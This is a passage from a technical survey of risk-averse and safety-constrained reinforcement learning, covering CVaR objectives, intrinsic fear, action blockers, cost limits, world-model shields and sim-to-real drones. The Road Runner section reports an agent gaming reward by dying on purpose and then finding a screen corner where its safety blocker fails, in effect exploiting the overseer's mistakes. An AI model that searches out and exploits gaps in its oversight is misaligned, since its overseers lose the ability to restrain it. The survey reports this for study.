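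Using a budget also means choosing a starting target, and a poor choice removes the agent's caution. If the target is below every return the agent could get, no action leads to a shortfall and all actions look equally good. If it is above every possible return, each extra point of return reduces the shortfall equally, so the agent maximises the mean. The target must lie in between to produce caution, and finding it requires accurate estimates for many starting targets.

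### Choosing a different objective

Another option is to replace the static CVaR with an objective that fits the Bellman equation. The nested CVaR fits, but it leads to the accumulating caution described earlier.

Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, developed a deep Q-learning agent along these lines. Their objective replaces each future reward with a blend of its mean and its CVaR, given the preceding state, and then averages over all the ways of reaching that state. With each move, the agent also chooses a threshold for the next reward. A modified reward penalises the agent when the next reward falls below this threshold, again following Rockafellar and Uryasev. They prove that the measure is time-consistent and that the Bellman equation converges.

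This objective accumulates much less caution than the fully nested CVaR. In Gagne and Dayan's example of an agent ten steps from its reward, the nested CVaR was about 0.001, although the real chance of survival was 60%. Yu and Shen's measure, with all the weight on CVaR, gives about 0.32 because it applies CVaR's harsher odds only to the last step, where the reward arrives, and the true odds to the other nine.

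The same feature is also a weakness, because an agent that dies early loses future reward, but if it receives no immediate penalty, the measure counts that death at its ordinary probability. To make the agent give a hazard extra weight, a designer would have to attach a penalty to the moment it occurs. On Ice Lake, the agent would give extra weight to the 50 points lost by falling through the ice, but not to the 100 points it could no longer earn at the goal. Yu and Shen reported a lower variance of returns when they tested their agent on a ten-state problem and a seven-state random walk, neither of which involved images.

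*Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) also optimises a nested CVaR, but focuses on how well the algorithm learns from limited data. Its "budget" is the number of training samples, not a target return. The algorithm keeps an estimate of VaR for each state and action and uses it to estimate CVaR, much as Stanko and Macek's does. When CVaR is taken over the worst fifth of outcomes, a return t below the VaR estimate V produces a target of 5t − 4V, so any error in V is multiplied by four in the target. That error then changes the value estimates, which changes the correct V, and training can become unstable.

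Their solution keeps the objective and changes the training schedule. Each state and action gets its own learning rate for V. For the first 60% of the samples, the agent tries whichever action it has updated least, and after that it mostly follows its current best policy. Over 20 runs of 856,000 samples each, on a simulated trading task with daily Bitcoin prices, these changes cut the average error in the Bellman equation by about 85%, from 1.22 to 0.19. On later prices not used in training, the agent earned 23.6% with a fifth of the volatility of holding Bitcoin, which earned 35.4%.

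An 85% reduction means that the estimates come much closer to satisfying their Bellman equation, but it doesn't show that the equation describes the risk a user cares about. In Hau and colleagues' first counterexample, a perfectly trained risk-level algorithm would have no Bellman error and still return 4 instead of 0.

### What follows for Ice Lake

The refutation removes a guarantee, so Stanko and Macek have no reason to believe that a policy trained for α = 0.3, say, is the best one for α = 0.3, or that the network's own CVaR estimate for that policy is correct. Their report that the agent took a direct route and a detour on Ice Lake still stands, and the refutation doesn't show that either route was bad.

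The invalid exchange of max and min may well do little harm in the lake environment. The exchange is safe if the adversary's worst move is the same whatever the agent does afterwards. At each update on the weak ice, the ice either breaks or holds. Breaking ends the episode with a loss of 50, which is far worse than anything a sensible agent would expect if the ice holds, so the adversary gives it as much weight as the risk level allows. The agent's later plans affect that choice only slightly, because the time penalty makes a late fall score lower than an early one.

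A separate weakness is that the published deep agent chooses by CVaR at a fixed α in every frame, without a threshold. In the three-action problem with α = 0.5, that rule picks the safe action or the large gamble in the first state, and either gives a CVaR of 0. The threshold that Stanko and Macek proposed does better. The algorithm's mistaken estimate of the whole distribution gives a VaR of 200, and with a threshold of 200 the small gamble has the lowest average shortfall. The agent would then get the best CVaR, 50, even though the estimate wrongly put it at 100. This one favourable case does not prove that the threshold works in general, because in longer problems the later estimates are themselves mixtures of several policies.

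Fixing the trained policy, playing a few thousand episodes and averaging the worst fraction of returns still gives a sound estimate of its static CVaR on that lake. Testing whether the false step matters with images would require a different lake, perhaps one where the ice can crack without breaking and push the robot off course, so that the adversary's worst move would depend on how the robot planned to recover.

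## Learning to predict and block known dangers

A CVaR agent learns about a danger only through the low returns that follow it. Designers often know in advance that an outcome, such as falling through the ice, is unacceptable, and they can label it whenever it happens. The agent can then use these labels to learn to predict the catastrophe separately from the reward, and use the prediction to avoid it.

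### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) begins with a fault in the ordinary DQN. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff stops collecting experience of falling, so safe transitions gradually push the old falls out of the replay buffer. Because all states share the network's weights, training on the safe ones also shifts the estimates for the cliff edge, and no data remains to correct them. Eventually the network may assign the edge a high value again, and the agent may walk off it. A table of values doesn't have this problem, because updating the entry for one state doesn't change the others.

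The simplest demonstration was a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and earns a reward equal to its height at every move. Each move shifts it left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and going past either end is fatal. A good policy only needs to move the player left above some threshold position and right below it. The DQN soon found a nearly optimal threshold, but then kept switching between that policy and one that always goes right. The player kept going over the edge at a constant rate, however long the DQN trained. Replaying stored failures more often did not help.

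A very large penalty doesn't fix this either. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the bottom of the screen in Pong a forbidden zone, with a penalty for entering it larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. Their agent used A3C, which adjusts action probabilities directly and is not a form of Q-learning. The agent mostly stayed out of the zone, but its violation rate levelled off above zero.

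An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 games, and a safeguard intercepted these attempts. To find the cause, the researchers made the agent always take its most probable action. When they also switched off learning, the attempts stopped. With learning left on, this did not help, so random choice was not the main cause. During continued training, the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

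Switching off learning before deployment therefore prevents further forgetting. But the network also cannot relearn what it has already forgotten, so it matters which saved copy is deployed.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network alongside the DQN to recognise states that tend to precede a catastrophe. The designer supplies a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, such as an impact sensor on a car. Training then adds these steps:

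1. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states before it on a list of danger states and the earlier states of that episode on a list of safe ones. The number k is the fear radius.
2. The second network learns to tell the two lists apart, from batches that are half danger states and half safe ones. Its output d(s) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The DQN subtracts this output, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from its usual target:

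target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · d(s′)

If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. In the earlier lava example, the target for a safe step was 3.5. If the second network gives the next cell a danger of 0.1 and λ is 40, the target falls to −0.5. The danger list supplies half of every batch throughout training, so past falls stay in the training data even if the agent stops falling.

In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and a factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear permanently stopped falling within 14 games. The radius mattered in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and a plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. In the unsuccessful runs with a short radius, the danger estimate exceeded 0.5 only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. A radius of 20 gave earlier warning. But early in training, games lasted fewer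 than 20 moves, so every state went on the danger list. The researchers therefore had to phase in the penalty over a million steps.

The Atari result is much less encouraging. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine among dangerous fish, Lipton and colleagues treated every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5. Over three runs, the agents with intrinsic fear scored significantly more points than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. They seemed to die less often early in training and later to trade more deaths for points. This may be because the penalty was at most half a point per step, less than the reward for shooting one fish.

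Research on fear as an internal signal continues in papers such as *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which draws on the biology of fear and on memory methods from machine learning.

### How the penalty biases the agent

Subtracting a penalty changes the objective, so the agent may learn a different policy from the one that earns the most reward. Lipton and colleagues argue that the best policy remains the best if it never enters the danger zone and the classifier is accurate, because the penalty then lowers only the returns of worse policies. They concede that this assumption can fail, for example when a pot of gold lies at the edge of a cliff.

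If the best policy spends a fraction ε of its steps in states with a danger estimate above zero, the penalty lowers its average score by at most λε per step. A policy that outscores it because of the penalty can therefore earn at most λε less real reward per step. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.01, that limit is 0.4 points, which is large in Adventure Seeker, where the maximum reward per step is 1.

The classifier also exaggerates danger in two ways. Its labels come from the whole of training, including early play by an unskilled agent, so it may label as dangerous some states from which a competent agent would easily recover. And because half of every batch consists of danger states, d overstates the probability of a catastrophe. For example, if 1% of all recorded states are danger states, then a state that leads to a catastrophe 1% of the time is of average risk. It appears equally often in the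 two halves of the batches, so the classifier's best output for it is 0.5.

### Vetoing the action

An agent penalised for a dangerous action can still take it. A blocker prevents this by checking each action before it reaches the environment and replacing any that it predicts will be catastrophic.

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. A convolutional network, the blocker, then learned from recordings of this oversight to predict which actions the person would have stopped. Because missing one catastrophe is worse than blocking several safe actions, the researchers set the blocking threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe, if possible, and raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. The blocker then permanently replaced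 the person, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning, and was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. A blocker works with any learning method because its only inputs are the image and the proposed action. The Pong blocker, trained on recordings of an A3C agent, also stopped every catastrophe when used with a Double DQN agent and with an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

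Road Runner, in which the player runs from a coyote, was harder. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat that level, where points are easier to earn, so agents learn to do this. An early blocker stopped the usual method, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without a blocker.

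The agent had in effect searched for the blocker's mistakes because they earned it reward. A blocker's accuracy on recorded data can therefore overstate how well it will restrain an agent that is still learning.

Human labour is another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four hours. An agent that already avoided the zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

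### When the fatal action comes early

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. But losing a point may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can reach the ball. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example from CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over lava. Once the character is in the air on the wrong course, it lands in the lava whatever the agent does.

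Ice Lake, Stanko and Macek's game, has the same difficulty, since the agent slides and can't stop immediately. A blocker that recognises only the last push before the weak ice would act too late. It has to block a push made some distance from the weak ice, at a certain speed and in a certain direction, even though the same push would be harmless at half the speed. Labelling earlier actions as dangerous helps only if the classifier can predict their consequences, which depend partly on what the agent does next.

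### A separate cost and a limit

Another approach keeps harm out of the reward altogether. The environment supplies a second number at each step, the cost, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its average return while keeping its average total cost below a limit b. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual method combines the two numbers with a multiplier m:

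maximise: average return − m · (average cost − b)

The multiplier m rises when the observed cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never goes under zero.

In the earlier example, the agent chose between a long route worth 8 and a shortcut worth 10 that ends in disaster 1% of the time. If a disaster now earns 0 and adds 1 to the cost, the shortcut has an average return of 9.9 and an average cost of 0.01. The designer tolerates one disaster in 200 trips, so the cost limit is 0.005. When m is zero, the agent takes the shortcut, and m rises because the average cost exceeds the limit. At m = 190 the two routes are equally good, because 9.9 − 190 × 0.01 = 8. Above 190, the agent takes the long route and has no disasters, so m falls again.

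The designer of an ordinary Q-learning agent had to work out the penalty of 190 beforehand. Here the designer chooses a tolerable accident rate, and training finds the penalty. But the best policy within this limit still takes the shortcut on half of its trips, causing exactly as many accidents as the limit allows.

A limit on the average cost also doesn't reflect how costs are distributed. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode has the same average as one that incurs 1,000 in one episode out of 50 and none in the others. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the CVaR of the cost, which is the average over its highest values.

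This kind of caution can prevent the agent from learning the task. In one of McCarthy and colleagues' grids, an earlier algorithm with a CVaR limit took neither the short risky path nor the long safe one, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the estimate. Their own agent explores by using optimistic estimates where its networks disagree, and it found the safe path. Both algorithms are actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and others evaluate them, and neither is an image-based Q-learner.

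### Imagining the cost first

The strongest image-based results come from agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the scene, reward and safety penalty that follow each action. The agent can practise or plan using these predictions, so it needs fewer real accidents to learn.

Much of this work uses Safety Gym or its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), in which simulated robots navigate among hazards. The newer benchmark also has vision-only tasks on a building site and on racetracks, with colour images and optional depth. *HASARD* (2025), another vision-based safety benchmark, classes Safety-Gymnasium as not stochastic. Few safety violations there are evidence that an agent can recognise and steer around obstacles, but weaker evidence that it can avoid chance accidents, like the breaking ice that CVaR agents should avoid.

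LAMBDA, the agent in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), considers many world models that fit its experience. It estimates reward optimistically and safety cost pessimistically, so uncertainty about a hazard counts against an action. On Safety Gym, it beat competing methods on both task performance and safety, but how to stay within the cost limit during learning remained an open question. Safe SLAC, the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), combines a learned model with a cost multiplier and performs about as well as LAMBDA on vision tasks.

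*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent with a world model. One version plans before every action. It uses the world model to simulate 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and estimates their rewards and costs. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it favours the most rewarding of those; otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest cost. It refines the favoured sequences over six rounds, then carries out only the first action. Another version skips this slow search and trains a policy on sequences simulated by the world model, using a multiplier.

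On five vision tasks, the second version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues used a stricter cost limit than usual, 2 instead of 25, and applied it to LAMBDA and Safe SLAC while leaving most of their other settings unchanged. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the older agents had not been tuned for the stricter limit.

Two racing tasks, both with images of 64 × 64 pixels, show how much reward the caution can cost. DreamerV3 ignores the cost signal.

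| Task and source of cost | DreamerV3 reward | SafeDreamer reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, skidding wheels | 775 | 763 | 580 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, hitting barriers and fences | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

Avoiding skids reduced the reward by almost nothing, while avoiding barriers reduced it by about a fifth. In a separate driving simulation, which supplied other measurements besides the camera view, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives. It still spent an average of 2.2 steps per drive colliding or off the road, even though it had trained on the same road.

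LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer show that an agent can learn to avoid labelled hazards from images. None of them is a Q-learning agent, so their results don't show that a DQN with a cost multiplier would do equally well. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions, training them under a cost limit and using a video world model to predict the costs.

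### A shield with foresight

A world model can also help a blocker stop actions whose harm comes later. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot on a grid where a conveyor belt leads into acid. If the robot looks only two cells ahead, it steps onto the belt before it can detect the acid, and then it can't get off.

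Their shield is attached to DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 continuations under the agent's current policy, each 15 steps long. A safety critic network estimates the cost beyond that point, which extends the outlook to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. If at least 99% of the continuations look safe, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to minimise cost chooses the action instead.

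| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

These counts cover all 40 million frames of training, with one run per agent. In Seaquest, the rules also counted some needless trips to the surface as violations, so the 69% reduction does not refer to deaths alone. Goodall and Belardinelli call the results preliminary. Their probability bound for the shield assumes that the world model is correct, so it doesn't cover hazards that the model fails to predict. Their later paper, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gave the method a stronger theoretical basis and reported better performance than other safety-aware agents on a set of Atari games.

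### A danger nobody labelled

Suppose a robot can cross a frozen lake by three routes. The direct route returns 100, but with probability 0.15 the ice breaks and the return is −50. The northern detour returns 90, but with probability 0.1 the robot gets stuck in slush and the return is −60. The southern detour always returns 70. The designer has labelled falling through the ice as a catastrophe but did not consider getting stuck in slush.

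The mean returns are 77.5, 75 and 70, so a plain DQN goes straight across. At α = 0.2, the CVaRs are −12.5, 15 and 70.

| Method | What the designer supplies besides the reward | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | Nothing | Direct |
| Intrinsic fear | A detector for falls, a fear radius and a fear factor | North |
| Blocker | Examples of actions that lead to a fall | North |
| Cost limit of 0.01 falls per trip | A cost for each fall, and the limit | North on at least 14 trips in 15 |
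| CVaR at α = 0.2 | The risk level | South |

The table assumes that training works as intended, that the fear factor is above about 17, and that the blocker acts before the robot starts to slide. The three methods that use labels avoid the ice and then choose the remaining route with the higher average return. The slush affects their choice only because its −60 lowers the average return of the northern route. The robot gets stuck on one northern trip in ten. The CVaR agent avoids both hazards without labels.

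This advantage depends on the reward. If the slush damages the motor but the damage shows up only months later, the recorded return of the northern route is always 90, and the CVaR agent takes it too. A detector for falls gives an agent a reason to avoid the ice even if the designer forgot to penalise falls in the reward, a mistake that no choice of α can correct. A designer could combine the approaches by setting a limit on the labelled catastrophes and maximising the CVaR of the remaining return. This would still not protect the robot from slush it had never met in training.

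## Whether risk aversion protects against changed dynamics

Slush that was absent from training is one example of a difference between training and use. Stanko and Macek present CVaR as a remedy for such differences and write that risk "can be seen as equal to robustness". They did not test this claim. It rests on a 2015 result by Chow and colleagues that a policy's CVaR is equivalent to its worst average return when the transition probabilities are wrong.

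### An adversary with a budget

The dynamics of an environment are its transition probabilities. Imagine an adversary who, at every step t, multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor δₜ. No factor may be negative, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Along every possible path through the episode, the product of the factors must stay within a budget η:

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η

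For a fixed policy, and with costs turned into rewards, the equivalence is:

CVaR(α) = the lowest average return the adversary can cause with a budget of η = 1/α

In the proof, the product of the adversary's factors along an episode is the factor by which the adversary changes that episode's probability. A budget of 1/α therefore limits this change to a factor of at most 1/α, which is the constraint in the dual form of CVaR.

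Suppose a robot has to cross two patches of ice, each of which breaks with probability 0.1. It gets 100 for crossing both and 0 for falling through, so its mean return is 81. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of outcomes includes all the falls, which have a total probability of 0.19, and successful crossings with a probability of 0.06. The CVaR is the mean return over that quarter, 0.06 × 100/0.25 = 24.

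The adversary uses its full budget of 4 on the first patch, where it raises the chance of a break from 0.1 to 0.4. The chance that the ice holds falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a factor of 2/3. If the ice holds, the adversary's budget becomes 4 ÷ (2/3) = 6, and it raises the chance of a break at the second patch from 0.1 to 0.6. The robot crosses both patches with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its average return is 24, the same as the CVaR.

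Any real change that stays within the budget leaves the average at 24 or more. If both patches broke with probability 0.4, four times as often as in training, the average would be 36.

Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the current state and the next one. In longer episodes, the equality can require an adversary whose choices also depend on earlier states. In three plays of the fair slot machine at α = 0.5, for example, the worst half consists of the sequences with at most one win. After a loss on the second play, the adversary must rule out a win on the third only if the first play was a win. The effects of a worn tyre or a wet floor don't depend on past luck in this way, so for such faults CVaR is a lower limit on the average return, possibly a pessimistic one.

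Static CVaR is less cautious than nested CVaR because it gives the adversary one budget for the whole episode, while nested CVaR allows for the worst outcomes at every step. But a small, permanent change in the dynamics can exceed this single budget. Suppose a robot slips on 5% of its moves in training and 10% in use, over 200 moves. A typical episode in use has 20 slips, and each such episode is 2²⁰ × (0.90/0.95)¹⁸⁰, or about 62, times as likely as it was in training. The change therefore exceeds the budget at any α above about 0.016. The policy may still perform well, but the equivalence no longer guarantees it.

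### Changes outside the guarantee

Reweighting can't raise an accident's probability above zero, as Godbout and Durand noted, and for an agent that learns from samples, an accident that never occurred in training effectively has zero probability. Real changes often create new outcomes, such as when a wider car scrapes a kerb that the old one always cleared.

The guarantee also doesn't cover new images, because the equivalence compares different dynamics under the same policy. If a change of lighting makes the network choose a different action in the same place, the policy has changed. Counting the image as part of the state would not extend the guarantee, because an unfamiliar image has zero probability in training.

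The guarantee also covers only the average return in the changed world, not the worst outcomes there. In the ice example, the change may use up the whole budget of 4, leaving none to guard against bad luck in the changed world. To protect the worst tenth of outcomes in a world where episodes may be up to four times as likely as in training, a designer has to train at α = 0.1/4 = 0.025.

Finally, the protection depends on the agent actually having the CVaR that the algorithm reports. Hau and colleagues' refutation leaves the equivalence intact, but it means that the algorithm can report too high a CVaR. In their three-action problem at α = 0.5, the reported CVaR implies an average of at least 100 under any change within a budget of 2, but such a change could reduce the average to 0.

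### Moved obstacles, noisy motors and a trained adversary

Chow and colleagues provide the most striking evidence for robustness. They planned a risk-neutral route and a cautious one (α = 0.11) on their grid, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 to simulate map errors. Over 20 altered maps with 20 runs each, the neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious one 5 times. On successful runs, the cost of the cautious route was only 4% higher. The policies received the robot's exact grid position, not an image.

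The equivalence doesn't explain this result, because when an obstacle moves into a free cell, entering that cell ends the mission, which could not happen on the original map. The cautious route probably survived because it kept its distance from obstacles. That distance was a precaution against the 5% of moves that went astray in the original problem, and it happened to help against errors in the map too. Risk aversion can therefore protect against a new hazard if avoiding it requires the same behaviour as avoiding the original one.

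Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned policies on simulated walking robots. They used an actor-critic method in which one network generates 51 sample returns and the other adjusts the action to raise the average of the lowest ones. The input was 18 or 24 numbers describing the body's position and motion, plus laser distances for one robot. After training, the researchers added random noise to the motor commands.

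On BipedalWalker, the cautious policies beat the neutral one at every noise level. On HalfCheetah, a mildly cautious policy based on the average of the worst 90% of returns did best at every level. On Walker2d, the neutral policy was the most sensitive to noise, and one based on the average of the worst half held up best. But the cautious policies also did better without noise, so some of their advantage may come from better learning, as in the Atari games. A lead that grows with the noise is better evidence of robustness, and among these robots Walker2d comes closest to showing one.

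*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turned the equivalence into a training method. The agent plays against an adversary, a second network that reweights the transitions within a budget. Both learn through PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The adversary needs access to the transition probabilities, so training requires a simulator. In the experiment, the agent crossed a grid beside lava, received its coordinates as input, and made a random move one time in ten. Budgets of 25 and 100 corresponded to α = 0.04 and 0.01.

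The adversary was most active at the start, next to the lava. With a larger budget, it also made random moves rarer in the open part of the grid, which let it regain some budget to use near the goal, where the lava was close again. The agents kept further from the lava as α fell, and matched a CVaR version of IQN at finding the best routes. Some runs of both methods ended with poor policies. Godbout and colleagues identified the best routes with a planning method from Chow and colleagues' paper, so the 2023 refutation also casts some doubt on whether those routes were the best. They tested the trained agents on the training grid, with and without the adversary, and left transfer from simulation to reality for later work.

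### Driving an unfamiliar car

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) changed the agent's body or the objects it handled. Their system, CARL, first practises in varied simulated environments and trains several networks to predict the effect of each action. In an unfamiliar environment, it uses these networks to simulate many possible outcomes of each plan. CARL continues to learn there, so the test does not measure zero-shot transfer.

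CARL has two cautious versions. One scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted returns, much like CVaR at α = 0.5. The other subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of a catastrophe, which requires labelled catastrophes in training. The researchers compared both with a risk-neutral planner that had the same varied training. The inputs were measurements such as position and speed, not images.

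| Task | Practice | Hardest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Lengths 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Both cautious versions delayed failure, but nearly every episode still ended in one |
| Turning a corner by car | Widths 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | Only the catastrophe version completed the turn |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Reward about 1,400 for the catastrophe version, 1,200 for neutral, 750 for the low-return version |
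| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Sizes 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | The catastrophe version dropped the balls least; the low-return version did about as well as neutral |

All three planners had practised in the same range of environments, so comparing the other two with the neutral planner isolates the effect of caution. Caution about low returns clearly helped with the pole, but it hurt the runner's performance and caused more dropped balls than neutral planning across the ball sizes tested. Predicting catastrophes helped in all four of the hardest tests, but slightly lowered rewards with familiar poles and cars. With the same network weights, adding the catastrophe penalty made the car drive more slowly and take a wider turn, while the neutral planner clipped the corner.

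### A drone that had never seen a real corridor

When an agent moves from a simulator to a physical machine with a camera, the images and the dynamics change together. In *CAD2RL*, an early success at this transfer, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions indoors using only simulated images. The drone was not risk-averse.

The network receives a single colour image and divides it into a grid of 41 × 41 cells. Each cell is an action, meaning "fly in this direction at a constant speed". Training had two stages:

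1. The network learned to predict whether an obstacle lay within one metre in each direction.
2. The researchers placed the simulated drone at random positions, tried every direction from each one, and then followed the current policy for a few steps. The network learned to predict the resulting return, which was higher the further the drone stayed from obstacles, up to a limit. A collision earned 0 and ended the episode.

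This method is related to Q-learning and uses the fact that a simulator can be reset to any position to try again. In flight, the drone simply took the direction with the highest expected return.

Sadeghi and Levine focused on varying the scenes. They built twelve corridors, trained on nine, and randomised the wall textures, lighting and furniture. The images were far from realistic, but they varied too much for the network to rely on a particular colour or texture. In a separate simulation of a real corridor, the drone flew 1.2 kilometres without a collision from about 40% of its starting points.

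They then flew real drones in two university buildings and compared the full method with the network from the first stage alone.

| Building | Method | Distance | Collisions | Average distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall | First stage only | 162 m | 13 | 12.5 m |
| Cory Hall | Full method | 164 m | 6 | 27.3 m |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | First stage only | 53 m | 7 | 7.6 m |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | Full method | 55 m | 4 | 13.7 m |

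Reinforcement learning cut total collisions from 20 to 10 over almost the same distance. If collisions are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Ten collisions in 16 minutes of flight was remarkable for a network that had never trained on a real corridor, but far too many for a machine flying near people.

The drone also flew up a staircase, although its training had included none, and avoided a chair that someone placed in its path. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it and was unlike anything in its training.

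To find out what made transfer possible, Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to recognise free space and tested them on 620 real images with measured depths. The network trained on randomised scenes beat those trained with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of Cory Hall, even though some of the test images came from that building. This task involved no flying and no reinforcement learning, so the benefit of varied scenes can't have come from caution.

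### Recent robots with cameras or caution

Recent drone studies use other methods to transfer vision from simulation to reality. In *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026), the drone converts noisy depth images into simplified shapes that look the same in both settings. It avoided trees and boxes in real flight without randomised training. *CMRL* (2026) retrained only the part of the network that interprets depth images, using about 5,000 real images, and kept the policy learned in simulation unchanged. Its drone flew through a dense forest at about 1.4 metres per second, but the evidence from those flights is qualitative.

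*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate methods for transfer and safety. The researchers randomised the simulated drone's thrust, drag and delays so that the policy would work on a real one, and used another method to limit safety violations. Ordinary PPO with penalties for danger sacrificed safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a mobile robot under a CVaR constraint, which limited its average cost in the worst tenth of episodes. Its success rate was 98.3% in simulation and 90.0% in reality, and its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. This constraint is equivalent to limiting average cost against an adversary that can make any simulated episode up to ten times as likely. Such an adversary could have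 raised the collision rate to 17%, so the equivalence covers an increase to 8.0%, provided the real collisions were of kinds that also happened in simulation. The real-world tests didn't include a risk-neutral robot for comparison, so they don't show how much CVaR helped.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to combining caution with vision. A "student" policy that acts from visual input learns its behaviour from a risk-aware "teacher". The risk-aware students performed about as well overall as risk-neutral ones, and in one picking task the risk-averse policies had a better average over their worst 20% of returns. These results are evidence that policies can remain cautious when they act from visual input, but they don't distinguish robustness to new dynamics from caution about ordinary bad luck.

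Among Q-learning agents, IQN has attracted particular interest for navigation because an operator can change its α after training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, warn that designers usually train at a fixed or random α and later adjust it by hand or from sensor readings, so the agent may have to act on preferences that were rare in its training. Their own agent trains on a wider range of preferences and then plans for the worst of them.

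### Caution and varied training together

Bodnar and colleagues' results with cautious grasping robots don't settle the question either, because the agents they tested in the real world had learned from recordings of real robots. To separate the effects of caution and variety, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose a robot can take a detour that always returns 8 or a shortcut that returns 10 on a dry floor and −20 on an icy one. It can't tell the floors apart in advance. Its choice depends on both the training floors and α:

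| Training floors | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All dry | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 5% icy | Shortcut | Detour |
| 50% icy | Detour | Detour |

If all the floors in training are dry, the shortcut always returns 10, and a risk-averse agent takes it just as a neutral one does. If the floors are randomised so that 5% are icy, the mean return is 8.5 and a neutral agent still takes the shortcut. The CVaR at α = 0.1, which gives more weight to the icy floors, is −5, so a risk-averse agent avoids it. With 50% icy floors, the mean itself is −5, and a neutral agent avoids the shortcut too. A designer can therefore get the same behaviour by making a hazard common in training or by making the agent cautious about a rare one.

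Zhang, Cheung and colleagues describe a 2016 method that combined risk aversion with varied simulations by training a policy only on the worst outcomes across a collection of simulated models. The equivalent experiment for agents that see images would train risk-neutral and risk-averse versions on both fixed and randomised scenes, then count the collisions of all four agents on the same physical machine.

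Such an experiment would still depend on what the designer chose to vary. Sadeghi and Levine's random wall textures included glass, but none of their simulated corridors had a door that reflected the corridor behind the drone, and lowering α would not have added one to the simulation.

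## Avoiding known dangers in unseen layouts

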